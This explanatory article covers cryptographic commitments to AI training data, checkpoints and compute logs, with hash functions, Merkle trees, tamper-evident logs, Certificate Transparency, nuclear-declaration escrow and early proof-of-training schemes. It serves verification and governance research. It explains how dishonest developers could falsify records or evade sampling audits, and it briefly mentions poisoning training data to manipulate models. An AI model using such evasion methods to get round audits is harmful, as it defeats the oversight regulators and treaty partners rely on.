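# Cryptographic commitments to AI training data, checkpoints and compute logs

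## What it means to commit to a training run

A cryptographic commitment to a training run is a short number that an AI developer publishes while keeping a record of the run secret. The record describes which data, code and chips the developer used to train a model, and how long the training took. The developer can reveal the record years later, and anyone who has the number can check that every bit of the record is unchanged. An inspector and a developer can therefore postpone an inspection without giving the developer a chance to alter the record undetected in the meantime.

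States have the most obvious use for this. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a government may refuse to limit its own AI work if it cannot tell whether a rival is doing the same, because one-sided restraint could leave it behind. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask how the United States and China would each check that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement. Most of the methods they survey need years of engineering first, and the ones that could start at once, such as data center inspections, need a degree of access that rivals seldom grant. Within one country, a milder version of the problem arises between a company that trains models today and a regulator whose powers the legislature has not yet written. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*,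 applies the same methods to both cases.

The matter is urgent because nobody can create a trustworthy record after the fact. A developer that writes its logs in 2032 for a 2026 run can write whatever suits it. If it published a commitment in 2026, it has to produce the 2026 version or nothing. The *developer* (many papers say "prover") trains the model, makes the record and commits to it. The *verifier* holds the commitment and later checks the opened record.

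### What there is to record

An AI model of the current kind is a very long list of numbers, its weights, together with a program that uses them. Training sets the weights. The developer starts from initial values, usually random ones that a program generates from a short number called a seed, and then repeats one operation thousands or millions of times. Each step takes a batch of data, measures how badly the model predicts it, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. A routine called the optimizer decides how large each shift should be, and for that it typically keeps running averages of earlier shifts. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write one step as

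(θ′, s′) = f(θ, s, d)

where θ stands for the weights before the step, s for the optimizer's values and similar bookkeeping, d for the batch of data, and f for the code. The random seeds travel with s or d. Out come new weights θ′ and new optimizer values s′, which are the inputs of the next step.

Someone who has the code, the settings, the seeds, the initial weights and every batch in its original order can in principle recompute everything else in the run. The order matters because the same documents in a different sequence lead to different weights. Checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, are therefore strictly redundant, but they let a verifier test the record without repeating the entire run. The verifier can start from one checkpoint, rerun the short stretch to the next (a *replay*) and compare the result with the saved weights. The comparison has to allow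 for small numerical differences between machines, which is a research problem of its own.

Shavit's *training transcript* consists of metadata (settings, seed and the error measure that training minimizes), the ordered sequence of data batches, and the checkpoints. He adds in a footnote that with a common optimizer such as Adam, the checkpoint should also include the optimizer's values. This point deserves more prominence, because resuming a run exactly requires the full *training state*, which consists of the weights, optimizer values, random seeds and position in the data.

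The transcript begins when data enters training, so a developer that commits only to its final batches fixes what the model saw but not where that data came from. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) divide a model's life into six stages, two of which come before training: collecting a raw corpus, and filtering and converting it into the final training set. They found that existing pipelines were not fully verifiable at the filtering stage, and that nobody had yet linked all six stages into one checkable chain.

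A *compute log* records which chips ran which work, when and for how long. Cloud providers already keep similar records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists cluster allocation logs, billing records and usage metrics as material for an audit, and notes that an auditor can estimate the number of arithmetic operations from chip-hours and an assumed rate of utilization. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate. Ten thousand chips running for 90 days make 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and does useful work 40% of the time, the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations; at 35% it is 2.7 × 10^25. Under a cap of 3 × 10^25, an auditor using the same log would find a violation if they assumed 40% and a lawful run if they assumed 35%.

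Such a cap is one of several kinds of rule that a record might help verify. Shavit also lists rules on training data (such as a ban on code for attacking computer systems), on training method (such as the share of steps that use reinforcement learning), and on how well the finished model may score on agreed tests. Baker and colleagues add halts, duties to disclose, and limits on models that specialize in military work. They observe that although these rules differ, most of the work of verifying them is establishing which models, data and code the developer actually used. This is a good reason to commit to a broad record now, before anyone knows which rule will matter.

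### Fixing the record without showing it

The tool that shrinks such a record to one short number is a hash function. It takes data of any length, a sentence or a terabyte of weights, and returns an output of fixed length, the *hash* or *digest*. SHA-256, a widely used example, returns 256 bits. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a page on which the US standards agency describes its approved algorithms, gives three properties that such a function should have:

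- *Preimage resistance*: given a randomly chosen hash value, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it.
- *Second-preimage resistance*: given one input, nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same hash.
- *Collision resistance*: nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash.

Second-preimage resistance and collision resistance sound alike, but the difference is important for a commitment. A second-preimage attacker has to match an input that already exists, while a collision attacker may choose both inputs, which is far easier. Somebody who hashes N files can compare about N²/2 pairs, so for a 256-bit output a match becomes likely at around 2^128 files, whereas matching one given file would take on the order of 2^256 attempts. NIST accordingly rates SHA-256 at 128 bits of strength against collisions and 256 against preimages. Its rating against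 second preimages falls slightly from 256 bits as the input grows, to about 222 for a one-terabyte checkpoint.

A dishonest developer is in the position of the collision attacker, because it writes the record itself and can prepare both an innocent version and a true version before publishing anything. The relevant security level is therefore 128 bits, which is still high. A machine computing 10^21 hashes a second would need about ten billion years to compute 2^128 of them.

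Collisions exist in unlimited number because there are more possible files than 256-bit outputs, so security depends entirely on the difficulty of finding one. For any fixed hash function, there is trivially a fast program that prints a collision, because the collision can be written into the program, but nobody knows how to find that program. Rogaway and Shrimpton's *Cryptographic Hash-Function Basics* therefore defines collision resistance for a function drawn at random from a family. It also shows that collision resistance implies the usual form of second-preimage resistance, since anyone who finds a second input with the same hash as a given one has found a collision. Collision resistance implies preimage resistance only to the extent that the function compresses its input substantially.

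Publishing a bare hash of a record commits the developer to that record but may not hide it. Suppose a developer publishes the hash of the number of chips in its newest cluster, which is known to be below a million. A verifier can find the number in about a second by hashing every number from one to a million and comparing the results with the published hash. The hash function can still be preimage resistant, because the standard definition of that property assumes a random input, and facts about training runs are not random. A rival that suspects the developer used a particular public dataset could test this in the same way, by hashing the dataset.

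The remedy is a *salt*, a string of secret random bits that the developer hashes together with the data. The commitment to a record m is

c = H(r || m)

where H is the hash function, r is the salt and the two bars mean "followed by". In the commit phase the developer draws r at random, 256 bits of it for example, computes c, and publishes c or hands it to the verifier. It keeps r and m to itself. In the open phase it reveals r and m, and the verifier computes the hash again and compares it with c. The length of the salt has to be fixed in advance. Otherwise the developer could move the boundary, and pass off the last part of the salt as the beginning of the record.

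This construction has the two properties that define a commitment. It is *binding* because, to open c as a different record, the developer would need a collision, meaning another pair of salt and record with the same hash. It is *hiding* because, before the opening, the verifier cannot test a guess about m without also guessing the salt's 256 random bits. Hiding requires slightly more of the hash function than preimage resistance, since a function could be hard to invert and still reveal half its input. Cryptographers therefore also assume that the output looks random to anyone who lacks the salt.

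No scheme can make both hiding and binding absolute. If only one record fits the commitment c, a verifier with unlimited computing power could search until it found that record, and if several fit, a developer with the same power could find a second one. A great many records fit a hash of a long record, so binding depends on a second one being infeasible to find. Whether that search will stay infeasible for thirty years is a serious question for records that are meant to stay sealed that long.

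A developer can open a commitment without letting a rival read the weights. In Shavit's scheme, the developer first reports only hashes of its transcript. Later it brings the real data, settings and checkpoints into a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. There the two sides check that the files match the hashes and run the agreed tests, and the verifier learns whether the tests passed. The developer can also open part of the record and keep the rest closed if it commits to each item separately, with its own salt. Merkle trees and hash chains, two ways of arranging hashes, keep this manageable when there are millions of items.

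### Checking a few items out of millions

A long run has too many steps for anyone to replay them all, and a training corpus has too many documents to read. A random sample is enough for many purposes. Suppose that k items in the record are false, and that the verifier checks each item with probability q, independently of the others. One false item escapes with probability 1 − q, all of them escape with probability (1 − q)^k, and so the verifier catches at least one with probability

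1 − (1 − q)^k.

If the verifier checks a random 1% of the steps (q = 1%) and 300 are false (k = 300), the chance of finding at least one false step is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. That chance is the same for a run of one million steps as for a run of ten million, though checking 1% of the longer run takes more work. It falls to under 10% if only ten steps are false, and to 1% if only one is. Sampling therefore works well for rules that a developer can only break in bulk, such as a compute cap, and poorly for a ban on one particular document.

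Shavit applies similar reasoning to chip inspections. He assumes each chip saves a trace of its work about once every ten days. Among 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run the size of PaLM, a large Google language model from 2022. For a run nearly four times as large, they would have to examine fewer than 800.

The formula holds only if the developer cannot predict the sample, so the developer has to commit before the sample is drawn. *OVIG* (2026) is a protocol for checking models that an outside provider trains to a public specification. The provider posts its commitment to the saved states before the protocol selects the intervals to audit, so the provider cannot replace the selected states with better-looking ones.

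A check can also miss a false item that it lands on. If this happens half the time, the effective q in the example is 0.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 300 false items falls from 95% to 78%. Liu and Sharma's security theorem has the same form. It bounds the chance that a single false update passes, and the chance that k false updates all pass is at most the k-th power of that bound. Their experiments replay 1% of the updates, so the bound for a single update is at least 99%, and it is higher wherever a false update might pass a replay.

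### Fixed, true, complete and surviving records

A commitment fixes a record but doesn't show that the record is true. A developer can invent a training run, hash the invented record with a fresh salt and publish a valid commitment to it. The main check on transcripts is replay, because invented checkpoints should not follow from one another when someone reruns the code. Compute logs are harder to test. An entry recording that a chip was idle on a given day contains no calculation to repeat, so the verifier needs evidence from elsewhere. Baker and colleagues discuss using power meters and network taps, which copy the traffic between machines, for this purpose.

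A commitment also does not show that the record is complete. Shavit encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts of their large runs, but concedes that this would not prove they had trained no other models. Baker and colleagues build their framework around two separate tasks, checking the uses of computing power that a developer declares and establishing that there are no large undeclared ones. The usual approach to the second task is to account for the chips. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the entries, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and the developer then has to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a design that would support claims that no such run took place, using a tamper-resistant processor attached to each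 AI chip. These approaches all assume that the verifier knows how many chips exist, which it cannot learn from a hash.

Finally, the record has to survive. The commitment is only 32 bytes long and easy to keep, but a single checkpoint may take up terabytes and costs money every year that someone stores it. Losing the salt is as bad as losing the data, because without it nobody can recompute the hash. Before the opening, the verifier can check that the files still exist by asking for random pieces. Ateniese, Burns and colleagues calculate in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession* that if a storage provider has damaged 1% of a file of 10,000 blocks, checking 460 random blocks has a more than 99% chance of detecting it. This is the sampling formula with the roles exchanged, with 460 draws that each have a 1% chance of hitting damage, and it also fails to catch the loss of a few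 bytes. The check only shows that the files existed on the day it was done. If they are missing at the opening, the verifier has to decide what that means. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as financial auditors do, but a developer that destroyed an incriminating record will give the same explanation as one whose storage failed. An agreement has to settle in advance how it will treat a missing record, because otherwise deleting the files becomes the easiest way for a developer to hide a violation.

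## Hash trees, append-only logs and sealed arms-control declarations, 1979 to 2019

Suppose a developer trains a model on 2^30 documents, a little over a billion, and wants to be able to open any one of them later while the others stay sealed. It could publish a salted hash of every document, but the list would take up 34 gigabytes. Ralph Merkle introduced a more compact method in his 1979 doctoral thesis, according to *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), a tutorial on later uses of the idea. In a *Merkle tree*, each hash above the bottom row is computed from two hashes below it, and the single hash at the top, the *root*, commits to all the documents. The developer publishes only the 32-byte root.

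### Building a tree and opening one leaf

Take eight documents, d0 to d7, and give each its own salt, r0 to r7. The developer first computes eight *leaves*, one per document:

h0 = H(0 || r0 || d0), h1 = H(0 || r1 || d1), and so on up to h7.

It then hashes the leaves in pairs:

h01 = H(1 || h0 || h1), h23 = H(1 || h2 || h3), h45 = H(1 || h4 || h5), h67 = H(1 || h6 || h7).

Two more rounds lead to the root:

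h0123 = H(1 || h01 || h23), h4567 = H(1 || h45 || h67), root = H(1 || h0123 || h4567).

To open d5, the developer reveals the document, its salt, its position and the hashes h4, h67 and h0123. The verifier computes h5 from the document and the salt, combines h4 with h5 to get h45, combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, and combines h0123 with h4567. If the result equals the published root, d5 was in the tree at that position. The three hashes the developer reveals are called an *inclusion proof*. Doubling the number of documents adds one hash to the proof, so for 2^30 documents the proof is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes.

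To open a false document at the same position, a developer would have to reach the same root from a different leaf, which would require a collision (two different inputs with the same hash) somewhere along the path. The proof also establishes the document's position in the list, because the position determines whether each hash goes on the left or the right. This is useful for training data, where the order affects the result. Each document needs its own salt because the proof discloses a neighboring leaf, here h4, and a verifier could otherwise check a guess about d4 against it.

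The 0 or 1 at the start of each input marks it as a leaf or an inner node, respectively. Without these labels, h01 would be H(h0 || h1), which has the same form as a salted leaf, and the developer could open it as a 32-byte document h1 with the salt h0. The same root would then fit either a list of eight documents or a list of four. Those 32 random-looking bytes could not pass for a web page, but they could easily pass for a random seed or the hash of a checkpoint, both of which appear in a training record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), which specifies a public log for website certificates, requires one-byte labels for this reason. It also requires the log's operator to sign the number of leaves together with the root.

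If the developer sorts the documents before building the tree, it can also prove that a document is absent. If the eight documents are in alphabetical order and a document x would fall between d2 and d3, the developer opens d2 and d3, and their positions show that nothing lies between them. For a billion documents, the two proofs total less than two kilobytes. However, this works only if the whole list is in order. A developer could put x near the end, where it does not belong, and still use d2 and d3 to "prove" that it is missing. A verifier who tests random pairs of neighbors would almost certainly miss one misplaced document in a billion. Reserving a leaf for every possible item solves this problem, because an item counts as present only if it is at its own leaf, but this is simple only when there are few possible items, such as the points on a map. Neither method rules out a copy of x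 with one character changed, which limits the usefulness of absence proofs for training data.

### Hash chains and outside witnesses

A simple tree suits a finished collection, whereas a compute log grows for as long as the developer keeps it. The oldest way to protect a growing list is a *hash chain*:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry and h_(i−1) is the hash the developer computed after the previous entry. Each hash depends on every entry so far, so changing the third entry changes the third hash and every later one.

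A hash chain does not by itself stop the owner of a log from rewriting it. To alter entry 400,000 in a log of a million, the owner changes that entry and recomputes the 600,001 hashes from there to the end, which takes a laptop about a second. The new chain is internally consistent, so the change can be exposed only by comparison with the old final hash, which somebody else must have kept. Once a rival holds that hash, the owner cannot alter any of the million entries undetected without finding a hash collision. The owner can still rewrite entries added since the last handover, so a developer that hands over its latest hash once a week has up to a week to rewrite recent events.

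Finding a witness was the problem that two researchers at Bellcore, an American telephone research company, set out to solve in the early 1990s. In Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, customers send the hashes of their documents to a time-stamping service, which adds the time and signs the result. The signature protects a customer from the service's mistakes. It is no protection against a service that helps a customer to back-date a document. Haber and Stornetta therefore made the customers witnesses for one another. The certificate for the nth request is

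C_n = (n, t_n, id_n, y_n; L_n), with L_n = (t_(n−1), id_(n−1), y_(n−1), H(L_(n−1))),

where t is the time, id the customer's number, y the hash of the document, and L a link to the request before. Each customer also learns who came next. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next customer for theirs, check that it contains the disputed hash, and continue along the chain for as long as they like.

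The service could back-date a document only by inserting its hash into certificates that other customers already hold, and post-date one only by knowing the contents of requests that nobody has made yet. Haber and Stornetta identify one fraud that remains possible, in which the service invents a chain of customers long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger. A state could do this, though a small company would find it very hard.

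Their second scheme makes such a conspiracy harder by seeding a random number generator with the document's hash and using it to pick k customers, all of whom must sign. If a fraction ε of the customers is corrupt, a forger needs on average ε^(−k) attempts to find a document for which the generator picks only accomplices. If 440 customers must sign, this comes to more than 10^20 attempts even when 90% of all customers are corrupt. Rival states can more simply give their latest hashes directly to each other, since each has as strong a reason as anyone to keep the other's hashes safe.

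A newspaper can also serve as the witness. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) proposed collecting the hashes from a whole period in a Merkle tree and printing one root a day as an advertisement, which libraries would preserve on microfilm. For a tree of N documents, each customer keeps their document and log₂ N hashes, and needs no further help from the service. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) includes 2018 photographs of Haber with *The New York Times* and Surety's then-current hash circled in red.

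A time-stamp proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not when it was written. A developer that commits only at the end of a run has had the whole run to prepare a false record. Haber and Stornetta found a partial answer in documents they call "tamper-unpredictable". In their example, a company produces many documents every day, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. If the company stamps them all on the day it creates them, it cannot yet know which ones to falsify. They suggest hashing each document into a daily log and stamping only the log, which would also reveal whether any document had since disappeared. A developer could do the same with its training and compute records. This would protect well against false records meant to hide breaches of rules that nobody had thought of at the time, but poorly if the developer already expected to break a rule.

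### Logs on machines that nobody trusts

Haber and Stornetta's customers could look after their own records. In the late 1990s Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered logs kept on a machine that works correctly until an attacker seizes it, such as an electronic wallet or a computer that records network intrusions. They wanted to protect the entries written before the seizure, even if the machine had been out of contact with any trusted computer.

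Their machine starts with a secret key, A_0, which a trusted computer elsewhere also holds. It encrypts each entry with a key derived from the current secret, A_j, and adds the encrypted entry to a hash chain. It then computes a *message authentication code* over the latest hash, which is a value that only someone with A_j can produce. Finally, it replaces the secret with its own hash, A_(j+1) = H(A_j), and erases the old one. An attacker who takes over the machine after entry t finds only A_(t+1), and would have to run the hash function backwards to read or forge an earlier entry. The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect this at the next contact. The scheme does not protect entries written after the takeover.

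An AI developer under a treaty does not fit this model, because it controls its machines from the first day. It could copy A_0 before the first entry and later regenerate any log it liked. Kelsey warned that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a message quoted in Travis H.'s mailing-list post *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006). The scheme becomes useful again if the secret is kept in tamper-resistant hardware that the developer cannot read. A developer that breaks into the hardware in 2031 can then falsify entries from that point on, but not the entries from 2026.

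Schneier and Kelsey also let machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs, which creates a lattice of chains. To rewrite one log undetected, an attacker would have to control the other machines as well. This adds little protection within a data center that has a single owner, but it would add more between cloud companies in different countries.

In their paper, they describe a version of the opening message short enough to read out over the telephone. It has only 22 digits, 20 of which are a shortened hash, and they note that it offers no resistance to an attacker who can choose both inputs, as a developer can. Such an attacker would find a collision among 20-digit hashes after roughly ten billion attempts, which a modern computer can make in minutes.

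Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) dropped the assumption that the logger starts out honest. In their model, the logger alone writes the log and may cheat at any time, so auditors repeatedly ask it to prove that a given event is still in the log and that the current log contains everything in earlier versions. A hash chain can provide both proofs, but only if the auditor receives every event or hash in between. Checking one randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million therefore takes 40 million hashes on average.

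Crosby and Wallach's *history tree* is a Merkle tree that grows from left to right and has a new root after every event. Once a part of the tree is full, its top hash never changes. The logger can therefore reconstruct any earlier root by treating all later leaves as empty, and can prove that an old root and a new one cover the same earlier events by sending only a few of the permanent hashes. They tested a prototype on one core of a desktop processor by replaying four million entries from their department's servers 20 times.

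| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the 80 million events | 14.0 GB |
| Extra storage for the history tree | 13.6 GB |
| Proof for one random event | about 3 KB (800 MB with a hash chain) |
| Events added per second, with a signature on every root | 1,750 |
| The same, with other processors making the signatures | 10,500 |
| Proofs per second for recent events, held in memory | 8,600 |
| Proofs per second for events anywhere in the log, read from disk | 32 |

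These speeds are ample for a compute log. If 100,000 chips each reported once an hour, the log would grow by 28 entries a second, and the 2009 prototype could handle about 60 times that rate.

The history tree can also carry summaries. If every entry has a number, such as the value of a bank transaction, each inner node can hold the largest number beneath it. The logger can then list all transactions above a certain value and prove that the list is complete, because the auditor sees that the largest number in every omitted branch is too small. In a compute log, the number could be how many chips were assigned to a job. A developer could reveal all its jobs above 10,000 chips, prove that it had left none out, and keep the smaller ones secret. It could defeat the check by logging one large job as many small ones, so someone would still have to check that the entries are accurate.

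Crosby and Wallach insist that none of this works without auditing. If the logger knows nobody will check a particular root, it can tamper with whatever that root alone protects. At least one honest auditor has to receive the roots and keep requesting proofs that the roots are consistent with each other.

### Certificate Transparency

The largest test of these ideas began in 2013 with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain, such as google.com. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and browsers accept them from many authorities, so one careless or dishonest authority can let someone impersonate almost any site.

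Under Certificate Transparency, an authority submits each certificate to a log, and the log's operator returns a signed promise to add it to a Merkle tree within a fixed time. Browsers can reject certificates without this promise. A domain's owner can check the logs for certificates it never requested. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a bad certificate, but make it likely that someone will notice.

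The operator must also show that it never removes anything, which it does with a *consistency proof*. Suppose an auditor saved the root of the example tree, H(1 || h0123 || h45), when it held only six documents. The tree has since grown to eight documents, and the operator sends the hashes h0123, h45 and h67. The auditor recomputes the old root from the first two and compares it with the saved one. The auditor then computes H(1 || h0123 || H(1 || h45 || h67)) from all three and compares the result with the new root. If both match, the first six documents are the same in both trees. For a tree of n leaves, the proof needs at most log₂ n + 1 hashes, rounded up, so 992 bytes suffice for 2^30 leaves.

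A dishonest operator can still keep two logs, each of which passes every consistency proof, and show them to different audiences. Laurie and colleagues concede this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out, the operator would have to keep up the deception forever, because a victim expects every later root to be consistent with the earlier ones. Since the operator signs its roots, it could not disown them if two users compared theirs. Likewise, a developer that gives one root to its own regulator and another to a foreign government can later open a different record to each, unless the two verifiers have compared roots.

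The logs soon exposed a failure at a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec. On September 14, 2015, it issued a pre-certificate, a binding announcement of a certificate, for google.com and www.google.com, which Google had not requested. Eijdenberg (2015) and a colleague at Google reported that they had found it through the logs, which Google's Chrome browser had required for certificates of this type since January of that year. Symantec said the pre-certificate came from an internal test, then disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, replied that Google had found several more, using only the logs "and a few minutes of work". Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, dates Symantec's improper testing to April 2009, more than six years before Google found the pre-certificate.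 The software developer Andrew Ayer later found another 108 bad certificates in the logs, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*.

In this case an organization declared only some of its own violations, and outsiders proved the omission from a record it could not edit. A treaty on AI would need the same kind of record. But the certificate logs had two advantages that a sealed training record lacks. Everyone could read the entries, and Google knew which certificates for google.com ought to exist, so it could spot an extra one immediately. Certificate authorities also had to use the logs if they wanted Chrome to accept their certificates, whereas an AI model works equally well whether or not its developer has recorded the training run.

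### A sealed list of nuclear sites

In arms control, a state that reveals where it keeps its nuclear weapons gives its rival a list of targets, but without such a list the rival cannot verify a reduction. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested in 2005 that cryptography might help. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed that states commit early to inventories of their warheads. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) worked out a full design for the talks between the United States and North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration at the start, and North Korea had reason to fear that its list would guide an attack if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, which North Korea has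 not adopted, its diplomats could have brought a sheet of paper with a single hash of the declaration.

The hash is the root of a Merkle tree whose leaves correspond to points on a map. Philippe and colleagues divide the country into a grid with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart, roughly a mile, which gives 7 × 6 × 60² = 151,200 points. They write each point's two coordinates as binary numbers and join them into an 18-bit key. The key describes the path from the root to that point's leaf, with 0 for left and 1 for right. A site therefore has only one possible place in the tree, and the proof for any point takes 18 hashes.

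North Korea probably has between 100 and 200 sites to declare, so nearly all of the leaves would be commitments to "nothing here". These empty leaves let North Korea prove that it has not declared a site at a given point, without revealing anything about the rest of the map. They need random salts too, because otherwise the Americans would soon learn to recognize their hash.

The leaf of a real site has two layers. The outer message contains a random number from North Korea, another from the inspectors, the type, coordinates and status of the site, and the hash of an inner message. The inner message lists the site's contents, such as the number of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium. North Korea can therefore reveal that a site exists but keep its contents secret until shortly before an inspection. The inner message needs its own salt because a small number of warheads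 is easy to guess. The inspectors' random number shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number. This applies a principle that Bayer and colleagues stated in 1992, that including something nobody could have predicted proves a document is recent.

Rivals may not trust the same hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose one, and that the escrow combine the two so that it stays secure as long as at least one of the functions is secure.

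Verification would begin with a freeze, in which North Korea stopped producing weapons material and agreed not to move weapons between sites, while satellites monitored traffic. It would then open one site at a time, in step with American concessions. Inspectors would visit each site, compare what they found with the inventory, and tag the items so that nobody could present them again elsewhere. If the talks failed halfway, the unopened sites would remain secret.

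The inspections establish that the declaration is correct, while the hash only ensures that North Korea cannot change it after learning where the inspectors will go. How much the visits reveal depends on who chooses the sites. Suppose that 15 of 150 entries are false and that inspectors visit 20 sites. If they pick the sites at random, they have about a 90% chance of reaching a false one. If North Korea sets the order, it can put all 15 last. Philippe and colleagues acknowledge that random choice would give the Americans more confidence, but expect North Korea to prefer to start with sites that are already known. Random choice would also require an addition to the design, in which North Korea commits to a numbered list of its sites as well. Only about one grid point in a thousand has a site, so points drawn from the map would mostly be empty countryside.

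A challenge procedure covers undeclared sites. If American intelligence detects suspicious activity, the United States names the coordinates and North Korea opens enough of that leaf to show whether it declared a site there. If it did, both sides wait for the scheduled inspection; otherwise, inspectors go there at once to check that nothing forbidden is taking place. North Korea cannot know which places American intelligence has already found, so omitting any site is risky from the start.

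Later proposals rely less on inspectors. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes giving every warhead a cryptographic "passport". A state would show that it keeps within its limits by using zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about committed data without revealing the data. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025), a report for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a state that limits its missiles without a treaty. The state would commit to a declaration of its silos, let a public random number generator select some of them, and show that those are empty while satellites photograph them.

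### What remains to be counted after a training run

All these schemes depend on the object still existing when the inspector arrives. An inspector can check whether a warhead is in a bunker. But a training run leaves behind a file of weights, which the developer can copy to any disk, and chips that have long since been used for other work. An inspector who enters a data center in 2032 cannot tell by looking at the chips whether they trained a declared model in 2026, trained a secret one or stood idle.

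For a *declared* run, replaying the training can replace the visit to the bunker, and it is a better check in one respect, because the commitment to a checkpoint doesn't go out of date. If the files survive, a verifier can rerun the same stretch of training in 2036 as well as in 2027. North Korea's inventory, by contrast, is accurate only while the weapons stay where they are, which is why the freeze and the satellites are needed.

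Opening the record is harder for an AI developer, however. When North Korea opens a leaf, the Americans learn a location, but North Korea keeps the weapons. A developer that opened a checkpoint the same way would be giving its product to a competitor, so Shavit's scheme confines the opened files to a cluster that both sides trust. The harm from disclosure probably fades faster for AI, since a missile base may still be a target after ten years, while a model of that age will have lost most of its commercial value.

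The challenge procedure is the hardest part to transfer, because an undeclared training run has no coordinates. A similar map could be built from chips and hours. A fleet of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours in a year, which fit into a tree of 2^30 leaves, and each leaf would commit the developer to either "idle" or the name of a run. A rival could then ask what a particular chip was doing in a particular hour, and the developer would have to reveal the answer it had committed to at the time. In North Korea, the answer "nothing here" would bring inspectors to the site. Inspectors can't observe a past hour, so the only evidence against a false "idle" is whatever a power meter or network tap recorded at the time. Both governments also know where North Korea's borders are, whereas the list of chips is itself a declaration by the developer, and a chip missing from the list has no leaf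 to challenge.

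## The first committed training records, 2020 to 2023

Although a verifier cannot inspect a finished training run directly, it can repeat part of the run. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed four ways to record a run so that a repeat would serve as evidence.

### A signed tree and a full rerun

The earliest came from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, was concerned with *poisoning*, an attack in which someone slips specially made examples into the training data to manipulate the finished model. Tests on the finished model are unlikely to expose this, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Berghoff proposed that the developer put everything that determines the outcome of training into a hash tree and sign the root. Besides a description of its own format, the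 tree contains:

- the model's architecture
- the training procedure, including the optimizer, settings and random seeds
- a numbered list with the hash of every item of training data
- the numbers of the items in each batch, in order
- the initial weights

The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the root, and compares the data with the listed hashes. It then repeats the whole training run. If the rerun ends with the finished model's weights, the listed data produced them. Berghoff points out that the data could still be harmful, so someone has to search them separately for poison.

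A full rerun takes as much compute as the original training, so Berghoff also describes a partial check. The developer adds checkpoints to the tree, each containing the weights, any values the optimizer needs, the step count and the indices of the items used before the next checkpoint. The verifier replays a random selection of the intervals between checkpoints. By the sampling formula, a developer with five false intervals among 2,500 goes undetected about 90% of the time if the verifier replays 50. Reducing that chance to below 10% would require replaying more than 900 intervals, over a third of the run.

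The developer also records the number of steps in each interval and could falsify it. It could report an ordinary number for an interval that contained many more steps on a large amount of undeclared data, and that interval would still be only one of the 2,500 from which replays are drawn. Berghoff considered replaying intervals where the weights moved unusually far, but saw that a developer could alter the neighboring checkpoints to even out the movement. An accurate compute log would help reveal the extra steps, since they take extra chip-hours.

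For a network of 134 million weights, which was large for the image models Berghoff had in mind, each checkpoint takes up to 1 GB, or 2 GB with the optimizer's values. The 2,500 intervals would need about 5 terabytes. Some of this space is taken up by Berghoff's hash tree over the individual weights, which adds about half their size again. A single 32-byte hash of the whole file would be enough for a replay, because the verifier needs the complete checkpoint anyway.

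Later designs kept the hashed data, ordered batches and checkpoints, but dropped Berghoff's assumption that a rerun gives exactly the same weights. That assumption usually fails because small numerical differences between runs build up. Berghoff writes that the tree's inner hashes leak nothing about the data, but without salts a verifier could check whether any public document is in the numbered list.

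### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) addressed a different dispute, in which a thief steals a model and both the thief and the owner claim to have trained it. The owner should be able to produce a record of the training that the thief couldn't fake with less work than training the model again. The same kind of record would let a company check work it had outsourced to computers it didn't trust.

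The developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the index numbers of the items in each batch and a hash of each batch. It encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and can publish or time-stamp the result. None of this changes the training.

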